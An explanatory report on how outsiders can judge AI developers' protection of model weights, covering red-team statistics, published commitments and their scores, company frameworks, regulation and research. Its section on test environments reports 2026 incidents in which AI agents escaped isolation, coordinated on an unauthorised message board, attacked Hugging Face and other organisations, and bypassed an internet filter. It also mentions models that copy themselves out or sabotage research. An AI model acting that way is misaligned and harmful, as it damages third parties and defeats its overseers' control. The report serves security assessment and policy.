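A successful test attack disproves a claim that nobody with the team's resources could reach the weights. Meeting one of RAND's levels is a weaker claim, that a system can "likely" thwart a certain grade of attacker, so one success doesn't strictly disprove it. But if attackers of that grade succeed only 10% of the time, two independent teams would both succeed only 1% of the time, so a developer whose defences failed against both would have difficulty justifying its claim.

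The assessor also has to consider what help the team had. If the developer gave the team an employee's account, its success shows that an insider or someone with a stolen account could do the same, but not that an outsider could have obtained the account.

A failed attack is weaker evidence, because it shows only that one team did not succeed with its budget and time. Another team might know a different technique, and a new weakness might appear a month later. Even many failures leave a surprising amount of doubt. Suppose a developer arranges ten independent attempts, each with the same chance p of success, and all ten fail. The highest success rate still compatible with that result at 95% confidence is the value of p for which ten failures in a row would happen 5% of the time:

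(1 − p)¹⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

The developer can't rule out that a similar attacker would succeed about one time in four. If the rate were 26%, ten real operations of the same kind would have a 95% chance of at least one theft. The next table gives the limit for other numbers of attempts.

| Independent attempts, all failed | Success rate still possible at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
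| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 30 | Up to about 10% |
| 100 | Up to about 3% |

Few developers could afford 30 serious attack exercises, let alone 100. The attempts are also rarely independent. If the same team tries ten times, it may overlook the same route each time, and its ten failures would then provide about as much evidence as one. The calculation also doesn't apply to a better-funded attacker, whose chance of success could be much higher.

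When a red team fails to reach its target, the developer can learn more by looking at how far the team got. The developer has less reason for confidence if the team ran out of time at the last barrier than if it never got past the first. An assessor can also start the next team where the previous one stopped, to test the remaining barriers without paying to repeat the earlier steps.

Attack exercises could also help test maturity scores. Researchers could have teams attack several developers with the same goal, budget and time, then compare the results with the scores the developers had reported beforehand. Because few companies train the most capable models, the study would probably need to include other organisations with valuable files.

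## What assessments have shown about AI developers

Most of what the public knows about the protection of model weights comes from the developers themselves. They publish policies, outsiders score them, and experts base part of their judgement on the policies and scores. Published findings from an independent examination of a developer's defences would be much stronger evidence, but developers disclose little of this kind. The *AI Safety Index* (2026), in which the non-profit Future of Life Institute grades nine developers, does not assess spending on weight security because companies rarely make it public.

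### Points for published practices

In 2023, 15 AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including one to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights. Apple signed up in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on whether their published documents showed that they had kept the commitments. Weight security had the lowest average score of the eight, at 17%, and 11 companies scored zero on it.

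The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, three of them about weights:

- Does the company have security controls specifically for its model weights?
- Does it have a programme to detect insider threats to its models or AI services?
- Does it limit access to the weights to people whose jobs require it?

A company earned a point only if its own publications showed that it did what the question described. The researchers ignored leaks, press reports and outside analysis, and stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024. Two of them scored each of the 480 answers separately and agreed on 363, or about 76%. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

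| Company | Controls for weights | Insider detection | Limited access | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No | 67% |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes | 67% |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No | 33% |
| Google | No | No | Yes | 33% |
| Ten others, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia | No | No | No | 0% |

The paper reports two different averages because it scores the sixteenth company, Palantir, in two ways. The detailed results give Palantir full marks by default because, as far as the researchers knew, it did not develop frontier models. This produces an average of 23%, with 10 companies at zero. The summary counts Palantir as a zero, which lowers the average to 17% and raises the number of companies at zero to 11. Leaving Palantir out would give an average of about 18%.

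A "no" in the table means only that the researchers found no adequate published evidence, so a company that keeps excellent defences secret gets the same score as a company with no defences. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that the companies had not promised to publish anything about their weight security. They also argue that most companies could say more without helping thieves, since at least one company had published enough to earn each of the three points.

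Small differences in wording could change a score by a third of the scale. Anthropic earned the point for security controls with a 2023 statement about measures it was still introducing. It missed the point for limited access because its policy described tools for managing access without specifically mentioning the weights. Salesforce sells insider threat detection but earned nothing for it because it had not said whether it used the service to protect its own AI systems.

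Meta's zero has a different explanation. The researchers assessed each company's flagship model, and Meta's was Llama 3.3, whose weights anyone can download. Those weights did not need protection, though Meta may have had unreleased models that did. The researchers criticise the White House for asking the same things of companies with very different businesses.

The study shows that the White House accepted promises without arranging for anyone to check them. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments define what counts as keeping them, and that companies report publicly on their progress, perhaps after six months.

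### A safety index with no grade for weight security

The Future of Life Institute published its latest index in July 2026, using evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven experts graded nine companies in six domains covering 37 indicators. Anthropic received an overall C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a C, and the other six companies a D+ or lower.

None of the index's 37 indicators is about weight security alone. The index instead covers how companies assess cyber security risks from their models, such as whether a model could help someone attack a network. The closest indicator to weight security is "risk treatment", which covers controls on access to models, safeguards against misuse, and evidence that these measures work.

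Reviewers could weight the indicators as they liked. If they had weighted everything equally, risk treatment would have made up a quarter of one of the six domains, or about 4% of the overall grade. Access to models would have made up about a third of that, or 1.4%, so fixing every weakness in how a developer protects its model weights would hardly have changed its grade.

The institute also sent the companies a survey, and five of the nine replied. One question asked how far they had implemented their safety frameworks, the policies in which developers say how they will handle dangerous models. It works like a maturity self-assessment with a single question:

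| Company | Its answer |
|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented |
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented |
| OpenAI | Implementation in progress |
| Z.ai | No official framework published |

Developers that choose the "substantially implemented" option are asked to list anything still missing. The published answers from Anthropic and Meta don't include a list. Google DeepMind says it has implemented everything required by its policy "and the risks we have detected". Under that wording, a security measure meant for a more dangerous model doesn't count as missing until Google decides one of its models is that dangerous.

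OpenAI's lower answer might mean that it had done less, or that it read the question more strictly. The institute can't tell which, because it can't verify what companies report and assumes that official reports are truthful.

### What Anthropic, OpenAI and Google promise

All three companies tie stronger security to what a model can do, but they describe the security differently.

Anthropic's main security promise is the ASL-3 Security Standard. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which scores such policies, quotes the standard's aim of being "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The standard covers criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, employees, and states that attack many targets with known techniques. It does not cover a state that singles Anthropic out with new techniques. The April 2026 version of Anthropic's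 policy commits the company to maintaining or improving these protections for models that could help people produce known kinds of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

The ASL-3 standard covers employees, but in May 2025 Anthropic revised the policy to exclude sophisticated insiders. This weakens the promise because the skilled engineers who work with model weights are the people best placed to steal them. A system at RAND's SL3 is supposed to withstand insiders, so an assessor shouldn't treat ASL-3 and SL3 as equivalent. In Anthropic's defence, the standard still covers less sophisticated insiders, and a trusted expert is much harder to stop than an ordinary employee who goes looking for files. But a customer who reads only that "employees" are in scope would wrongly think the standard covers all of them.

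OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets two danger levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High requires security controls, and one that reaches Critical can require OpenAI to halt development. An internal advisory group recommends whether the safeguards are sufficient, but the company's leaders decide and can reject the advice. OpenAI may also adjust its safeguards in response to risks from other developers' models. It would have to acknowledge this publicly, keep the overall risk of severe harm from rising, and remain more protective than the other developers. An assessor therefore has to find out which safeguards currently apply, as well as which ones the framework describes.

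Google's framework, updated in April 2026, is the easiest to compare with RAND's work because it uses RAND's levels.

| What the model could do | Recommended security |
|---|---|
| Give serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation | SL2+ |
| Greatly speed up AI research | SL3 |
| Automate AI research | SL4 |

Google's framework recommends SL4 only for a model that can automate AI research, so the recommendation does not show that Google's weights already have that protection. Google adopts RAND's goals and principles for each level, but not the benchmarks. Without an agreed list of measures, an outsider has no obvious way to check whether Google has reached SL4.

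None of these promises includes a numerical target for how often an attack may succeed. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gives Anthropic a score of 10% for its containment thresholds because the company offers only a vague figure for the resources it should devote to containment. A proper target might be that a criminal group succeeds in at most 10% of its attempts. Anthropic could publish that target immediately, but proving that it meets the target would be expensive, because about 30 independent attacks would have to fail before anyone could claim it with 95% confidence, by the calculation in the previous section.

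### Whether the leading companies are near SL2 or SL3

Some estimates put leading developers at about SL2 or SL3, but little public evidence supports them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on advanced AI, notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights from cybercrime syndicates and insiders. Those are roughly the attackers that SL3 is meant to stop. Other developers have made no public security commitments.

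A company that is still working toward SL3 could reasonably be placed between SL2 and SL3, but this is a guess based on the company's goal. The company might be further behind than it admits.

The value of an estimate depends on what its author has seen. Someone who recently ran attack exercises against the company has information that the public doesn't, while someone who has only read the company's policies is repeating the company's own claim in RAND's terms. Anyone who quotes an estimate should therefore give its author, its date and the copies of the weights it covers, because without those details a customer learns little more from the estimate than from the policies.

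The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes, without assigning levels, that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. It adds that private companies may be unable to develop adequate protection alone, partly because they lack access to governments' classified information about threats. This lack of access is a reason to be especially doubtful when a developer claims, without outside confirmation, that it could stop a state attacker.

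Developers invite outsiders to test their models before release, and customers can easily mistake this for a security assessment. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, Meta lists outside testers who examined its model for deception, loss of control and cyber security risks. Such tests may show whether a model could help someone break into a network, but they don't assess how well Meta protects the model itself from being copied.

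Even those results may be only partly public. OpenAI told the institute that confidentiality agreements cover pre-release testing, and that it has the final say over what appears in its system cards, the reports it publishes with new models. It also said some testers, including government bodies, prefer to keep their full findings private.

### Test environments that were not isolated

Incidents in 2026 provided evidence that didn't depend on how companies described their security. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that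 about 700 had joined the attack.

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before OpenAI knew that the boundary of its test had failed. According to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI worked out four days later that its agents had probably carried out the attack.

Anthropic had similar failures. On 30 July it disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured evaluations dating back to April (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*). In September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got past a filter on internet addresses and questioned an outside chatbot (Press Trust of India, *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*).

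These incidents show that two leading developers were wrong about where some of their systems could connect. If a reviewer had asked in the spring whether the test environments were isolated, the staff would probably have said yes and believed it. The incidents did not involve the theft of model weights, and they don't show that an intruder could have reached the weights, since a test environment may be separate from the systems that hold them.

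OpenAI had already told the Future of Life Institute that it was taking this kind of risk seriously. It wrote that a very capable model with a tendency to copy itself out or sabotage research could plausibly succeed. It also described an automated system that monitored its agents' full conversations in "all standard internal coding agent deployments". An assessor would need to ask whether a hacking test counts as a standard deployment.

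A technical check would have been more useful than another question. An assessor can run a harmless program inside the supposedly isolated environment and test whether it can reach a machine outside. The developer can repeat the check whenever someone changes the configuration, since a change can open a gap in the boundary. The same check applies to the isolated networks that RAND recommends for weights at its highest security level.

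### What the rules require

Companies can voluntarily sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Under its sixth commitment, signatories must adequately protect their models from theft and unauthorised access throughout the models' lifecycle. Each company must state which attackers it intends to stop and take measures that meet this goal, including protecting unreleased weights and guarding against insiders.

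Like RAND's approach, the EU's starts with the attacker. It requires a company to state its security goal, put measures in place to meet it, and provide some assurance that they work. A company can choose a modest goal and meet it, so readers should look at the goal before asking whether the company complies.

Illinois's SB 315 requires large developers to publish a framework describing how they handle catastrophic risks, and to follow it. The Future of Life Institute groups it with similar state laws in California and New York that are in force or due to take effect. The law mainly requires a public statement, but this is stronger than a voluntary promise because the developer is legally bound by what it writes. That could also encourage cautious wording. A lawyer may prefer "appropriate access controls" to "no more than 50 people can reach the weights", because the company is less likely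 to break the first promise and outsiders are less able to check it.

Section 1513 of the US defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 directs the defence department to develop a framework of cyber and physical security standards for the AI it buys, building on existing schemes such as CMMC. A developer doesn't have to demonstrate compliance until the requirements appear in its contracts. The department's wording of those requirements will determine whether the developer must make a statement, pass an audit or undergo a test. CMMC uses both self-assessments and outside assessments.

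On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with the White House that covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The external auditor improves on the 2023 commitments, which had no mechanism for checking compliance, but the accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. How much it helps protect weights will depend on whether the auditors examine live systems or only policies, and whether a company can choose which systems they see.

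### Four ways to enforce security

These rules have weaknesses similar to those Mitch and colleagues found in a study of seven American schemes in other industries. They concluded that a scheme needs a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a means of enforcement. Schemes that handled any of these poorly had more frequent security gaps. By that standard, the White House accord is weak on enforcement, even if its auditors turn out to be good.

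The researchers outline four options for AI developers. The earlier discussion of candour covered the strictest and the loosest. Under the other two, the government could authorise developers to sell to federal agencies, or an industry consortium could certify its members.

| Option | How outsiders would check | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government enforces standards | Audits, inspections and government penetration tests | High | High | High |
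| Government authorises developers for federal use | Third-party audits and regular vulnerability scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certifies developers | Third-party audits and regular vulnerability scans | Medium-low | Medium-low | Low |
| Companies regulate themselves and cooperate with government | No compulsory checks | Low | Low | Low |

These ratings are the researchers' judgement, based on the seven schemes, interviews and published literature. No country has tried all four options on AI developers and measured the results.

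Under the strictest option, Congress would pass a new law, and a new institute in the Commerce Department would enforce it. Only this option would cover every developer of high-risk models, and its requirements would include protection against attacks by nation-states.

Federal authorisation would affect only developers that want the government's business, so the government might have to keep the requirements moderate. The requirements would also depend on the sensitivity of the government's data and the harm a failure could do, so an agency might approve a developer's public service for handling its documents without anyone examining the research cluster where the developer keeps its next model.

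If an industry consortium issued a security certificate, engineers who know how developers work would help write the requirements, which might make them more practical and companies more willing to follow them. But the consortium would want members to join and stay, so it would be under pressure to keep the standard low. Its main sanctions would be corrective plans, public disclosure and withdrawal of the certificate, and these would matter only if customers or investors cared about the certificate.

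Self-regulation would cost developers the least. The government could still help by sharing intelligence about attackers, offering penetration tests and giving companies access to its systems for vetting staff. This help would address weaknesses that companies have. For example, a private company can't easily discover that a job applicant has links to a foreign intelligence service. However, the developers that most need help could decline it.

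Mitch and colleagues think the choice of option should depend mainly on how dangerous policymakers expect AI to become and how much they trust the market to produce good security. Policymakers have good reason to accept the burden of the strictest option if they believe a stolen model could contribute to a catastrophe. If they see weights as ordinary trade secrets, they might leave the decision to the companies, since the companies would bear most of the loss.

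### Research on stronger evidence in Britain

All four options would work better if developers could prove more about their systems. The UK government's *Secure AI infrastructure* (2026) describes a joint research programme between its technology department, the AI Security Institute and the National Cyber Security Centre on protecting weights and other sensitive assets. In January 2026 they asked companies and researchers for information about threats and promising technologies, with replies due by the end of February. The consultation offered no funding or contracts.

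The programme lists eight possible areas of research. Several could give an assessor better evidence than a conversation with staff:

- **Attestation:** a computer produces evidence that it is running approved hardware, software and weights. An assessor could check that evidence directly.
- **Digital rights management:** technical controls make copied weights harder to use, and confirm that a system is running exactly the weights its owner approved.
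- **Monitoring of fast internal networks:** defenders watch the connections between AI chips and storage, where an intruder might move from one machine to another or collect the weights.
- **Confidential computing:** researchers would adapt this hardware protection to AI systems and look for stronger evidence that it works.

The other areas include advanced cryptography and defences against people who try to reconstruct a model from its answers.

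Attestation would help with some of the errors that have appeared in self-assessments. If a company reports that every server runs the approved settings, an assessor can check that claim against evidence from the servers themselves. But attestation can't show that the approved settings are safe, because an environment with a badly designed boundary could still pass the check by running as planned.

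The UK government asked respondents how they would test and compare the proposed technologies, and how much each would reduce speed and convenience. It planned to use the replies to design technical pilots, including structured evaluations in a controlled environment. Published results from such pilots would be especially useful if they showed how often realistic attacks succeeded with and without each technology. Developers could then make better-informed choices between the technologies, and assessors would know how much to trust each one.
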